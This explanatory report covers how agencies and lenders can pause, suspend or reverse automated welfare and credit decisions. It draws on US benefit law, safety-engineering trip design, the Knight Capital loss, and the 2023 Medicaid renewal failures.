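# Stopping and reversing automated decisions in welfare and credit

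## What can be stopped in an automated decision, and what happens in the meantime

Automated decision-making in welfare and credit is the use of computer systems to grant, refuse, suspend or end benefits and loans, with or without a person taking part. *Automated Decision-making* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian government agencies, describes systems ranging from programs that calculate a payment rate from a formula in legislation to tools that use machine learning to make predictions. Some systems make the decision themselves, while others recommend one to an official or only gather facts, for instance by comparing a claimant's details with another agency's records. *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, AUTO-WELF's summary of research in eight European countries, describes a similar range, from fixed decision trees to risk scores and chatbots, with much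 of the automation running where claimants cannot see it.

A faulty rule or bad data feed repeats its mistake in every case that passes through it, so an agency or lender sometimes needs to pause an automated process, meaning to halt it temporarily for all cases or for a defined class of cases. How a pause affects people depends on which step it halts and what they had before the process reached them.

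### From data match to money

Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a monthly US payment to people on very low incomes who are old, blind or disabled, illustrates the steps. The Social Security Administration's *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997) is an instruction to SSI staff, which the agency still had online in October 2026. Recipients must report changes in their income, but some report late or never, so the agency compares its records by computer with those of other federal and state agencies (the data match). A record that may affect someone's payment produces an alert at a local office (the flag). A lender's system would typically produce a score at this point. Staff then verify the information and decide whether the payment should change. The recipient gets advance notice before the payment falls or ends.

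The agency could put a stop at any of these steps:

- If it stops the match, no new alerts arise, but it also loses sight of real overpayments.
- If it lets the match run and holds back the alerts, nobody's payment changes, and staff can examine the alerts to see how many are wrong.
- If it holds the decisions, verified cases pile up.
- If it holds only the effect, staff go on deciding, but no payment moves until somebody releases it.

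Stopping a decision late lets the agency learn more, because it can see what the system would have done. It also leaves fewer safeguards to keep an error from affecting someone's bank account. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats the moment just before an output takes effect as the most important for human oversight, because an operator can still prevent the harm.

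Since 1988, U.S. law has barred agencies from acting on a computer match to "suspend, terminate, reduce, or make a final denial of" a federal benefit until an officer or employee has independently verified the information. The agency must also tell the person what it found and offer a chance to contest it. This is a default-stop, a rule that halts something unless a stated condition is met. It halts the automated process at the decision step in each case, while the payment continues.

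The White House budget director left that stop in place in August 2025. In *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay*, Vought (2025) announced a four-year waiver of a different requirement, the formal agreement that agencies must sign before they match data. The waiver covers matches through Do Not Pay, the Treasury's portal for screening payees before money goes out, and agencies that use it must still verify and give notice. The statute counts federal loans and loan guarantees as benefits, so it protects federal borrowers but not customers of private banks. A match may also provide too little information to decide a case. Ortiz (2026) pointed out in *An Overview of the Do Not Pay System* that the portal does not necessarily contain everything an agency needs to verify eligibility for a payment such as a loan.

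The Social Security Administration can skip verification when its data board has found that the matched records cover only identity and benefit amounts and are very likely accurate. It uses this exception for matches with three federal bodies that pay veterans', railroad and civil-service benefits. The computer then posts the data, generates the notice and adjusts the payment, unless something in the record needs further work. Because no member of staff reviews the match before the payment changes, the agency can stop these automatic adjustments only by switching off part of the system.

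Having a person at the decision step is not always an effective check either. The EDPS warns that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. The briefing describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave hiring and lending professionals recommendations from two systems, one of them built to reduce bias. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones.

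### What a person has while the automation is off

If an agency or lender switches off its automated decisions without assigning staff to take over, pending cases remain undecided.

| Decision | What the person has beforehand | What the person has if the automation simply halts |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a benefit in payment | A regular payment | The same payment |
| Deciding a new benefit claim | No payment | No payment, for as long as the halt lasts |
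| Deciding a new loan | No loan | No loan, for as long as the halt lasts |
| Cutting an existing credit line | A credit limit | The same limit |

When an automated decision system is halted, people who already have a benefit or credit keep it, and the agency or lender bears any cost. The agency goes on paying some people who are no longer entitled, and the lender leaves credit open to some who will not repay. Applicants get nothing during the halt, which they can hardly tell from a refusal. Engineers use the term "safe state" for the condition a system should enter when it fails or somebody stops it. Turning off an automated decision system is not always safe in this sense, because it puts benefit recipients in a safe state but not applicants.

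Even for benefits already being paid, the table holds only where the law makes payment the normal condition, as it does for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. *Furnishing Medicaid*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a state to keep covering eligible people until it finds them ineligible, so cover continues if the system that makes those findings is off. *Maintaining services*, in the same code, generally bars the state from cutting services before a hearing that the person requested in time.

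The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) grants food aid for a fixed certification period. Under the federal rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Recertification*, no household may take part beyond that period without a new determination. The Code of Maryland Regulations' *Recertification* has the same provision at state level. This too is a default-stop, but here the payment stops. If a state switched off the system that handles renewals without replacing it, households would lose their food aid one after another as their periods ran out, even though nobody had decided against them.

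The scope of a halt also matters. Ortiz describes federal payment processing as largely automated, and halting the payment run itself would cut off everyone paid through it, entitled or not.

Delay also affects benefit claimants and mortgage applicants differently. A claimant who waits may receive back pay. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees SNAP, has told states to calculate benefits back to the date of application when processing takes more than 60 days but less than a year. But a late mortgage approval is of little use to the applicant if the seller has found another buyer by the time the bank's system is running again.

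During a pause, applicants need a fallback procedure for deciding cases or making payments. A welfare agency might have staff decide claims by hand, or pay everyone a provisional amount and settle any difference later. A lender can have loan officers decide the waiting applications, but it can hardly lend provisionally to everyone who applies.

### Two kinds of error

A wrongful denial is a refusal, suspension, reduction or termination that affects someone who was entitled or creditworthy. A wrongful grant is a payment or loan to someone who was not. The usual statistical terms are confusing here because they can give two wrongful denials opposite names. When a fraud detector flags an honest claimant, that is a false positive, but when a credit model fails to approve a sound borrower, most people would call it a false negative.

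A wrongful denial mostly harms the person refused. A benefit agency saves money in the short run, while a lender loses the interest that a good customer would have paid. A wrongful grant first costs taxpayers or the lender money. The recipient may bear some of that loss later, since agencies try to recover overpayments, and a borrower who could not afford the loan still owes it.

Payers have good reason to look for wrongful grants, and Vought cites a 2019 US statute that requires federal agencies to review the available databases before they release funds. No comparable check catches wrongful denials at that point, because a person who has been refused has no pending payment to screen. Pausing terminations prevents wrongful denials but lets wrongful grants continue, and pausing approvals does the reverse, so anyone who proposes a pause has to say which error it is meant to prevent.

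### Slow, diffuse harm

Wrongful denials tend to cause harm slowly and to spread it over many people who do not know one another. Each loss is small compared with the sums the agency or lender handles, is discovered late or never, and can be only partly reversed.

If an office issues 10,000 denials a week and 3% of them are wrong, it wrongly refuses 300 people a week, or 15,600 a year. None of them can see the others' cases, and each receives a letter that looks exactly like a correct refusal. Some will assume they filled in the form badly. Others will appeal, and the office will treat each appeal as a separate case.

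Spot checks are of limited help because, as the EDPS notes, sampling finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect and may miss errors outside the sample. If the invented office rechecked 100 of its denials each week, it would find about three mistakes, which it could easily attribute to bad luck, and the other 297 people wrongly denied would hear nothing.

Indiana outsourced the processing of welfare applications in two-thirds of its counties to IBM, which handled them remotely with an automated system. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) measures the effect using linked records on nearly 3 million recipients. One year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15% in SNAP, by 24% in Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (cash aid) and by 4% in Medicaid. Wu and Meyer attribute the differences between the programmes largely to how burdensome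 renewal was in each. Much of the fall in Medicaid enrolment persisted after the state got rid of the system.

Those figures count everyone who was no longer enrolled, and some of them may not have been entitled. *Program Recertification Costs*, a study of SNAP renewals, comes closer to isolating the people who wrongly lost benefits. Some households got an interview date late in the month, which left them less time to rebook if they missed it. A late date cut the rate of successful renewal by 22%, which should not happen if everyone who failed to renew were ineligible. The households that dropped out because of a late date were as needy as the average participant. Their losses over the following year averaged $600 each but varied widely, since many returned to the programme quickly while a quarter stayed off for more than a year.

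For a household in that last quarter, the missing money can lead to rent arrears and then eviction. A family wrongly refused a mortgage may lose the house it wanted to buy. Paying the benefit or approving the loan a year later does not reverse the eviction or recover the house.

### Pausing, suspending and revoking

People use "stopping" to mean three different things. A pause halts a process. In a payment suspension, the agency withholds one person's money while it checks whether they are entitled to it. For example, SSI staff can suspend payments to a recipient who does not answer requests for information, once the staff have gone through set steps. Revocation withdraws a decision already made and puts the person back, as far as possible, where they would have been without it.

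None of the three automatically brings about the other two. If the invented office pauses its system, it spares the next 300 people, but those it has already refused remain refused. A pause can even prolong payment suspensions if the halted process is also the one that resolves doubts and releases the money.

Revoking automated decisions takes preparation. The office first has to find the people affected by searching its past decisions, so it needs records of how the system reached them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to plan in advance how they will repair errors where a decision could seriously harm someone, and accepts less preparation where the effect is brief and easy to reverse. Someone also needs the legal power to replace the computer's decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's guidance asks officials who commission Australian federal legislation to consider whether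 the replacement decision is itself open to review on its merits (*Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making*, 2026).

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restoration of lost benefits* requires a state that discovers its own error cost a household SNAP benefits to restore them without waiting for a request, even if the household no longer qualifies for the programme. The state generally goes back no more than twelve months from when the household asked or the state found out, whichever came first. For any month in which the file does not show that the household was eligible, the household must prove that it was, or it counts as ineligible for that month. The state also deducts whatever the household owes it on an unpaid claim.

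A household that wrongly loses $200 a month for 20 months before anyone notices has gone without $4,000. If it can still prove its eligibility and owes the state nothing, it gets $2,400 back. It does not recover the other $1,600 or any late fees on bills it left unpaid to buy food.

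## How safety engineering decides when a machine should stop

Chemical plants and nuclear reactors have protection systems that shut a process down when a measurement shows it is becoming dangerous. Engineers call this a trip. They decide in advance what triggers a trip, what state the process should end up in and who may restart the process. A welfare agency or lender that wants to be able to pause its automated decisions has to decide the same things.

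The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, has two standards on the subject. Manufacturers of safety devices follow IEC 61508, which covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general. IEC 61511 is for companies that design and run such systems in process industries such as chemicals. IEC (2003) set out the definitions and design rules of IEC 61511, and IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) is a later edition of that standard, based on the 2010 version of IEC 61508.

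### A reactor trip, step by step

The 2003 edition divides a protection system into sensors, a logic solver that determines whether to trip, and final elements, such as valves or switches, that physically bring the process to a safe state. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shows how these parts work together when the pressure of a reactor's cooling water rises too high:

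1. Four sensors measure the pressure independently.
2. An electronic switch on each sensor's line compares the reading with a trip threshold, a value fixed in advance at which the process stops. In the manual's example it is 2,385 pounds per square inch. If the reading goes above that, the switch turns off.
3. Logic circuits monitor the four switches. One switch turning off has no effect, but two cut the power to the coils that hold the reactor trip breakers closed.
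4. The breakers open and disconnect the mechanisms that hold up the control rods. The rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction.

The reactor is now in its safe state. IEC requires a tripped system to stay in that state until somebody resets it, unless the plant's safety specification provides otherwise. Without this latch, a process could restart by itself as soon as the pressure fell below the threshold, while the cause of the rise was still present.

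In this design, the reactor can run only while its protection system has power. If a sensor's line loses power, the logic circuits register an alarm, and if the breaker coils lose power, the rods fall and shut the reactor down. Engineers call a design fail-safe when a failure leads to the safe state without anyone having to act. This design is fail-safe for loss of power, which the NRC describes as the protection system's most likely failure. IEC also requires a manual means of stopping, such as an emergency button, that works even if the logic solver fails.

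The control system, which keeps the pressure steady in normal operation, is separate from the protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The control system can read some of the protection system's sensors but sends no signals back, so a fault in the controls cannot disable the emergency shutdown.

IEC requires engineers to write down the safe state, the trip thresholds, the response time and the rules for manual shutdown and reset before they design the system. They must also set a maximum rate of spurious trips, which are stops triggered when nothing is wrong. A protection system that shut a plant down every week for no reason would be expensive, and operators would soon want to switch it off.

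### How many sensors must agree

A sensor can miss a real fault or signal one that does not exist. Willeke (2016), in *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities*, described the dilemma this creates for particle accelerators. If either of two sensors can stop the machine, it is well protected but often stops unnecessarily. If both must agree, it rarely stops unnecessarily, but one broken sensor can leave it unprotected. Unnecessary stops are a serious problem at accelerators that produce intense light for research, because thousands of researchers share them in small teams, and a team can lose all its allotted time to frequent interruptions.

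Suppose that each sensor misses a real fault 1% of the time and gives a false alarm in 5% of checks when nothing is wrong, and that the sensors err independently. If either of two sensors can trip the system, the system misses a fault only when both sensors miss it (0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%), but it trips falsely whenever at least one gives a false alarm (1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%). If both must agree, the system misses a fault whenever at least one sensor does (1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%), but it trips falsely only when both give false alarms (0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%).

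Willeke suggests adding a third sensor to solve this problem. If any two of the three can trip the system, it misses a fault only when at least two sensors miss it. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

| Sensors needed for a trip | Chance of missing a real fault | Chance of a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
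| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Any two of three | about 0.03% | about 0.73% |
| Any two of four, as in the reactor | about 0.0004% | about 1.4% |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree leads to fewer missed faults and fewer spurious trips than relying on a single sensor. The choice among the other rules depends on how much harm each error does. If a real fault is present at one check in 1,000, stopping when either of two sensors raises an alarm is better than requiring both only if a missed fault does at least about 4,800 times as much harm as a spurious trip. A reactor accident easily meets that condition, but a week's delay in noticing faulty benefit denials may not if every spurious pause leaves thousands of applicants waiting.

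### One cause that disables every sensor

The table assumes that the sensors fail independently. But three pressure sensors may share a pipe, and a blockage in it would make all three read wrong. The IEC calls this a common cause failure.

Suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses come from such a shared cause. Each sensor still misses 1% of faults, but all of them miss the same 0.1% of faults. The two-of-three rule now misses about 0.12% of faults, four times as many as before, and the either-of-two rule misses about 0.11%, eleven times as many. Adding sensors hardly helps, because even a hundred would miss 0.1%. This is why the reactor's four channels have separate wiring, cabinets and power supplies, and the system monitors other quantities besides pressure.

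Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had two trip breakers, and opening either one would have shut down the reactor. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, both failed to open on an automatic signal on 22 February 1983 and again three days later. Improper maintenance had caused excessive wear in the relays that should have opened them. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. The *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* records that the second time they did this about 30 seconds after the signal, using a different set of relays in the same breakers.

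The plant's instruments had recorded the first failure, but the staff did not realise what had happened and restarted the reactor, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. The regulator fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then. It also required reactor operators across the country to analyse every unscheduled shutdown and decide whether a restart was safe, and to test safety equipment after maintenance. At plants like Salem, the automatic signal now had to reach the second set of relays too.

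Extra equipment was a debatable answer to bad maintenance. In NRC minutes of an advisory committee meeting (NRC, 1983), W. Kerr asked how adding a different shutdown system would address poor maintenance and poor management. A second mechanism is unlikely to wear out in the same way at the same time, but the same staff can neglect both.

The IEC distinguishes random hardware failures, whose rates engineers can predict, from systematic failures, which result from mistakes in design, software or procedure and have no predictable rate. A faulty rule in a benefit system is a systematic failure, so running it on a second computer would produce the same wrong answer.

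### Testing, bypassing and adjusting the trip

A trip system may sit idle for years, so a fault in it can go unnoticed until the system is needed. Engineers run proof tests to find such faults. Willeke calculates the effect of testing for two redundant components that each fail once every 480 hours on average. If staff check both daily and repair any fault at once, the chance that both fail within the same day is (24/480)², or 1 in 400, so the pair fails about once in 9,600 hours. By the same formula, checking every other day would halve that interval to 4,800 hours.

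Technicians can test the pressure channels while the reactor is running. They first set one channel's output to "tripped", so that the logic circuits count it as an alarm. Then they feed in an artificial signal and vary it until the electronic switch turns off, which shows whether the threshold is right. If they skip the first step, the control room receives a warning. During the test, an alarm from any one of the other three channels is enough to stop the reactor. With the error rates in the table, the chance of a spurious trip would rise from 1.4% to about 14% per check, but the reactor would not lose protection.

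Staff sometimes have to disable part of the protection for testing or repair, which engineers call a bypass. Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes the IEC 61511 rule that operators must keep the process safe by other measures during a bypass and limit how long it lasts. An agency that suspends staff checks to clear a backlog also creates a bypass. Under the same rule, it would have to set an end date and put another check in place until then.

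Operators can also adjust the threshold. Willeke recommends setting it low at first, when nobody has much experience with the machine, and raising it later to reduce unnecessary stops. Operators need a way to protect the settings, because a wrong value could let the machine damage itself.

### Stock markets and the Knight Capital loss

Stock exchanges have automatic stops called circuit breakers. Under US rules that took effect in 2013, all share trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except near the end of the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A halt may give some investors a worse price, but they keep their shares and cash and can trade again when the market reopens.

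Knight Capital, a US brokerage, had no effective way to stop its own trading system. A press release from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013) reports that a faulty software update in July 2012 reactivated a defective function left in the firm's order router. On 1 August, the router could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while processing 212 from customers. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million.

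Knight had set capital limits in advance, as the regulator's market access rule required. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note, explains that brokers must also have controls against erroneous and duplicate orders. But unlike a reactor's trip threshold, Knight's limits did not trigger an automatic stop, because its financial controls could not block orders that exceeded them and it had not linked the account that received the trades to its automated controls.

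Knight also had a warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error in the router. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The pause delay, the time from the first warning to the stop, was therefore at least 45 minutes, in a business where a one-minute delay was expensive.

Knight's error would have been easy to detect automatically. The SEC faulted the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison would have shown nearly 19,000 orders going out for each one that came in. Stopping the router immediately would have delayed a few hundred customer orders. If 3% of a welfare agency's refusals are wrong, the agency has no such obvious discrepancy to look for, and a pause would keep many more people waiting for something they need.

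### What carries over to benefits and credit

Agencies and lenders can still fix a threshold in advance. The managers who would have to stop a system have often promised savings from it, and without a threshold they can argue over each new figure. For example, an office could commit to pausing its denials if staff overturn more than a certain share of the ones they recheck. Choosing that share is a statistical problem, and it is difficult when errors are rare. Willeke's advice on thresholds suits a new decision system, so the office could start with a low threshold and raise it only after establishing that the early stops were spurious.

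Independent signals are also useful, but harder to find than in a reactor. Suppose an office monitors appeals, complaints and the results of its own rechecks, and pauses its denials when any two of the three look bad. If its denial letters are so confusing that people do not know they can object, both appeals and complaints stay low. Even if the rechecks then show a serious problem, they cannot trigger a pause alone. The office would do better to let a bad recheck result stop the denials by itself and accept more unnecessary pauses.

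Rechecks also have a common cause problem, because staff who consult the same faulty data as the computer will confirm its mistakes. Staff need another source, such as the claimant's payslips or a phone call to the employer.

Welfare and credit offices can rehearse failures in almost the same way. An office can feed in invented cases with known answers to see whether its checks catch wrong decisions, much as technicians feed an artificial signal into a pressure channel. It can also switch the automation off for a day and have staff decide claims by hand. That would show how many cases they can handle and whether the payment run still works without the automation.

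Salem shows why a reset should wait until somebody has found the cause. Complaints to an office may fall only because the stopped system is no longer issuing refusals, so a fall in complaints is not enough reason to restart it. However, a long search for the cause is harder on benefit applicants than on electricity customers, who can get power from other plants. The latch should therefore keep the automation off while a fallback procedure handles claims.

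### Where the comparison breaks down

A reactor has the same safe state whichever sensor raises the alarm, but automated benefit and credit decisions have no single safe state. Halting them protects people who already have benefits or credit, but not people applying for them. An agency therefore needs one safe state for terminations and another for new claims.

Even in a plant, some safe states last only as long as someone keeps controlling the process, as IEC notes. Continued benefit payments are similar because they depend on a working payment run.

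IEC also requires engineers to identify states that are safe separately but dangerous together, such as several parts of a plant releasing material into the same emergency storage and overloading it. Similarly, sending one doubtful claim to a member of staff is safe, but if a pause sends 10,000 claims a week to an office that can decide 1,000, the fallback itself causes delay, and the backlog reaches 36,000 after four weeks.

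The sensors differ even more. A pressure gauge responds within moments, but an appeal requires a wrongly refused claimant to understand the letter, notice the mistake, know how to object and have the energy to do it. If an office wrongly refuses 300 people a week and the first appeal decisions take 12 weeks, it will have refused 3,600 before anyone can learn of the problem from those decisions. For safety functions that control a process continuously and have no backup, the IEC requires the system to detect a fault and act on it before the dangerous event can occur. Appeals would often be too slow to meet that requirement for a household behind on its rent.

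Lenders have a worse blind spot because they never see whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. They do find out when they approve a bad loan, because the borrower stops paying.

In a plant, the usual response to doubt is to stop, and a spurious trip mainly means lost production. An agency that refuses a claim whenever information is missing also stops by default, but what it stops is the payment, and the harm it should guard against is people going without money they are entitled to. IEC 61511 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, so it can't be used directly to weigh wrongly withholding a payment against wrongly making one.

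### Proposed overrides and runtime checks

Recent proposals adapt these ideas to software that acts on its own, but they have been tried only on invented cases. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a "Runtime Assurance Contract" for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in a series of steps. The agent must pass every mandatory check before it can act, for instance that its information is current and that any required reviewer is available in time. A check that fails or has an unknown result blocks the action, even if the agent scores well elsewhere.

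This rule would protect a claimant whose benefit is about to end, but not an applicant waiting for one. It also works like the either-of-two rule with more sensors, so each added check makes spurious stops more likely. Ten independent checks that each give a false alarm 5% of the time would stop about 40% of sound actions.

Zabolotnii compared the contract with a rule that adds up risk scores, using constructed cases in which a coding agent tries to write to a file. With its original settings, the scoring rule let through 56 of 63 actions it should have blocked. After Zabolotnii tuned it in hindsight, it made the same decisions as the contract. On further cases that another company's AI model wrote without access to the checks, the contract let through 35 of 79 faulty actions because it had no check for those faults. Zabolotnii does not claim that the results establish safety in real use.

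The other proposal, in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025), is about who may stop a system. The paper notes that existing rules, including the EU's duty to make high-risk AI systems stoppable, do not fully specify who outside the operating organisation can order a stop. The proposal would let engineers pause a city's power, building or traffic controls for up to four hours, a municipal controller for up to 72 hours and a civic board for up to 30 days. The municipal controller's pauses would depend on thresholds adopted in advance, and each paused system would switch to a fallback its operators had already tested in drills and simulations.

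In one of Mushkani's simulations of a power shortage, customers with medical or accessibility needs lost 5.61 times as much electricity as everyone else, relative to their normal demand. With the override, the ratio fell to 0.69 while the total cut stayed the same. This improvement follows largely from the set-up, since the original controller put these customers at a disadvantage and the fallback capped the disparity. All the data were synthetic, and the organisations that advised on the project did not endorse any particular threshold.

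The proposal does not cover benefits or credit, and its shorter time limits would not suit them. A four-hour pause may be long enough to deal with a faulty traffic signal. But a welfare agency that paused denials for four hours, or even 72, would have to restart them or find authority for a longer pause before the people already refused had received their letters.

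## United States: benefits paid until a hearing, and Medicaid terminations halted in 2023

People who receive welfare benefits in the United States can often stop a termination by asking for a hearing before it takes effect. The agency then keeps paying at the old rate until it decides the appeal, which is called continued benefits or "aid paid pending". Each request protects only the person who makes it, and that person must have received the notice, understood it and responded quickly. In 2023, faulty renewal systems in about 30 states ended Medicaid coverage for eligible people, many of them children. The federal regulator then had to halt terminations for whole groups of people, whether or not they had appealed.

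### A hearing before the money stops

Continued benefits grew out of a case that New York City welfare recipients brought in the late 1960s. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) describes how the city ended someone's aid at the time:

1. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible discussed it with them, and recommended termination if the doubts remained.
2. If a supervisor agreed, the city sent a letter giving its reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official for a review and could send in a written statement.
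3. If the higher official upheld the decision, aid stopped at once.
4. The recipient could then ask for a full hearing before an independent state officer. Those who won got back everything the agency had withheld.

Three officials might consider a case before the money stopped, but the recipient never got to speak to the official who made the final decision. The Court held that this violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Welfare goes to people with no other resources, so ending it during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone who has to look for food and shelter is also less able to fight an appeal. The state's rules required a full hearing within 10 working days and a decision within 12 more, but the state did not keep to those limits.

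The Court required an oral hearing before termination. The agency must give its reasons in time for the recipient to prepare, and the recipient may present evidence, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must base the decision on the evidence from the hearing and explain it. Written statements were not enough, because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case and could not get professional help. A state that kept paying until the full hearing would not need to hold an earlier one. A federal regulation due to take effect that July was to require states to continue payments in this way under the main family welfare programme.

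New York had argued that stopping payments promptly protects public money. The Court accepted that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people during an appeal, since most of them would have no money to repay it. But it held that the recipient's need outweighed this loss, and that the state could limit the cost by holding hearings quickly. Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying even people who had obtained benefits by deliberate fraud.

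Continuing benefits until a hearing can also give an agency a reason to check applicants for longer before it starts paying them, because payments become harder to stop.

### Why disability benefits came out differently

George Eldridge first received Social Security disability benefits in 1968. Four years later, a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health and then decided that he was no longer disabled. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, decided in 1976, the Court held that the government could stop his benefits before an oral hearing. It weighed three factors, which courts still use:

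1. what the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to get the decision wrong, and how much an additional safeguard would help
3. what the safeguard would cost the government, in money and in administrative work

*Goldberg* was decided before this test existed, but its reasoning fits the test's three factors. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23* (1976) reprints the *Eldridge* opinion, which compares the two programmes.

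| Factor | Welfare, in *Goldberg* | Disability benefits, in *Eldridge* |
|---|---|---|
| The person's loss | Recipients have no other means of support | Benefits do not depend on poverty, so a recipient may have other income or be able to claim welfare |
| Risk of error | Disputes often turn on whether officials believe someone, and an oral hearing helps | Disputes turn mainly on medical reports, which doctors can supply in writing |
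| Cost to the government | Considerable, but less important than the recipient's need | Considerable, and enough to outweigh the smaller benefit of an earlier hearing |

The parties disagreed about how often the disability programme made mistakes. One side cited a reversal rate of 58.6% among people who had pursued their appeals past an initial reconsideration, and the other cited an overall rate of 3.3%. The higher figure leaves out people who gave up earlier, while the lower one treats all of those people as correctly terminated. The Court did not rely on either figure. If an agency used reversals as a trip threshold, its error rate would likewise depend heavily on which cases it counted.

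Justice William Brennan, who had written the *Goldberg* opinion, dissented. He pointed out that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, his family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession. The majority had reasoned that a typical recipient might have other resources, but Eldridge did not have enough. Congress later allowed people whose disability benefits end because of medical improvement to choose to keep receiving them until a hearing decision, though they may have to repay them if the appeal fails.

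The second factor matters for automation because it depends on how well the existing procedure works. If a new computer system makes more mistakes than the caseworkers it replaces, a safeguard that used to be adequate may no longer be enough.

### Asking in time

Federal Medicaid rules generally require a state to give at least 10 days' notice before it ends someone's coverage. To keep coverage during an appeal, the person must generally ask for a hearing before the termination date in the notice. The state need not continue coverage when the only issue is a change in the law. If the state wins, it may recover the cost of services it provided only because of the appeal.

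SNAP, the food aid programme, also gives 10 days' notice, and a household must ask within that period to keep its old benefit while it appeals. The old benefit continues only until the household's certification period ends, so an appeal made near the end may protect it for just a few weeks. A household that loses the appeal owes the difference. The state can deduct the debt from later benefits, but unless the household committed fraud, it can normally take no more than 10% of the monthly benefit or $10, whichever is greater. If a state cuts a household's benefit from $300 to $200 and the household keeps the old amount for three months before losing its appeal, it owes $300, which the state could recover by deducting $20 a month for 15 months.

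The risk of debt can deter people from using the continued benefits meant to protect them. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a ruling on Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee described a woman with severe lung disease who went without care for two months after TennCare wrongly ended her cover. She did so partly because TennCare had told her she might have to pay back the cost of any care it covered during an appeal.

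People in Tennessee have 40 days to appeal, but must do so within 20 days to keep their cover during the appeal. In 2019, a computer error led TennCare to send a notice that a child with spina bifida would lose cover on 23 July. Her mother, who said she never received the notice, appealed by phone on 24 July, the day before the child was due to have an MRI scan. She was one day too late to keep the cover.

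New York argued in *Goldberg* that most people don't challenge a termination. If that is still true, continued benefits protect only a minority. For example, if an agency wrongly terminates benefits for 300 people a week and one in ten asks for a hearing in time, 30 people keep their benefits and 270 lose them, although all 300 had the same right.

### How the 2023 renewals went wrong

States suspended most Medicaid terminations in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and could resume them from 1 April 2023. By then, many more people had Medicaid. In Tennessee, the number had risen from about 1.4 million to 1.7 million. The federal government asked states to catch up on all their overdue renewals within about a year.

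The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, requires states to first try to renew each person's coverage automatically, using information they already have, such as wage records. If that information is enough to confirm eligibility, the state renews the coverage without asking the person for anything. Otherwise, it sends the person a form to provide only the missing information. If nobody returns the form, the state ends the coverage. This is called a procedural termination because the state ends coverage over missing paperwork, without finding the person ineligible.

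Some state systems ran the automatic check for each household as a whole. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter to all state Medicaid directors, illustrates the correct procedure with a mother, Maria, and her four-year-old son, John. Their income is twice the federal poverty level. Their state covers adults up to 133% of that level and children up to 210%, so its records show that John still qualifies. The state must renew his cover immediately and send a form only for Maria. If she does not return it, she loses her cover but John keeps his.

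A faulty system would send a form for both parent and child and end cover for both if nobody returned it. Children were especially at risk because they qualify at higher incomes than adults. The median state covered children up to 255% of the poverty level, while most states' limit for adults was 133% or lower. A parent who knows she earns too much has little reason to return the form, so the households least likely to respond may often have included a child who was clearly eligible.

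Under the correct procedure, if Maria returns the form with proof that the family's income is 230% of the poverty level, the state must still reconsider John's case too. He would then move to the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), which covers children in families with incomes somewhat above the Medicaid limit.

### The order to pause and reinstate

CMS sent the letter on 30 August 2023. It told every state to test its renewal system and to report any problem by 13 September. States with the fault had to stop procedural terminations immediately for everyone who might wrongly lose cover because of it. They also had to restore cover to those who had already lost it, correct their systems and prevent further wrongful terminations in the meantime. For this last step, a state could choose among several interim fixes:

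- It could keep processing renewals but have staff check every household that had not returned its form, and renew the members who were still eligible.
- It could suspend renewals for the affected households until it had corrected the system.
- It could extend the affected people's cover by up to 12 months from their scheduled renewal.
- It could propose another method for CMS to approve.

Checking by hand leaves the fewest ineligible people covered, but it requires enough staff, and CMS acknowledged that a state with many affected households might not be able to do it. Suspending renewals gives the state time but creates a backlog, so CMS let states that suspended renewals for September and October 2023 extend their catch-up period by two months, from June to August 2024. Extending coverage by a year spreads the work out further but keeps some ineligible people covered the longest.

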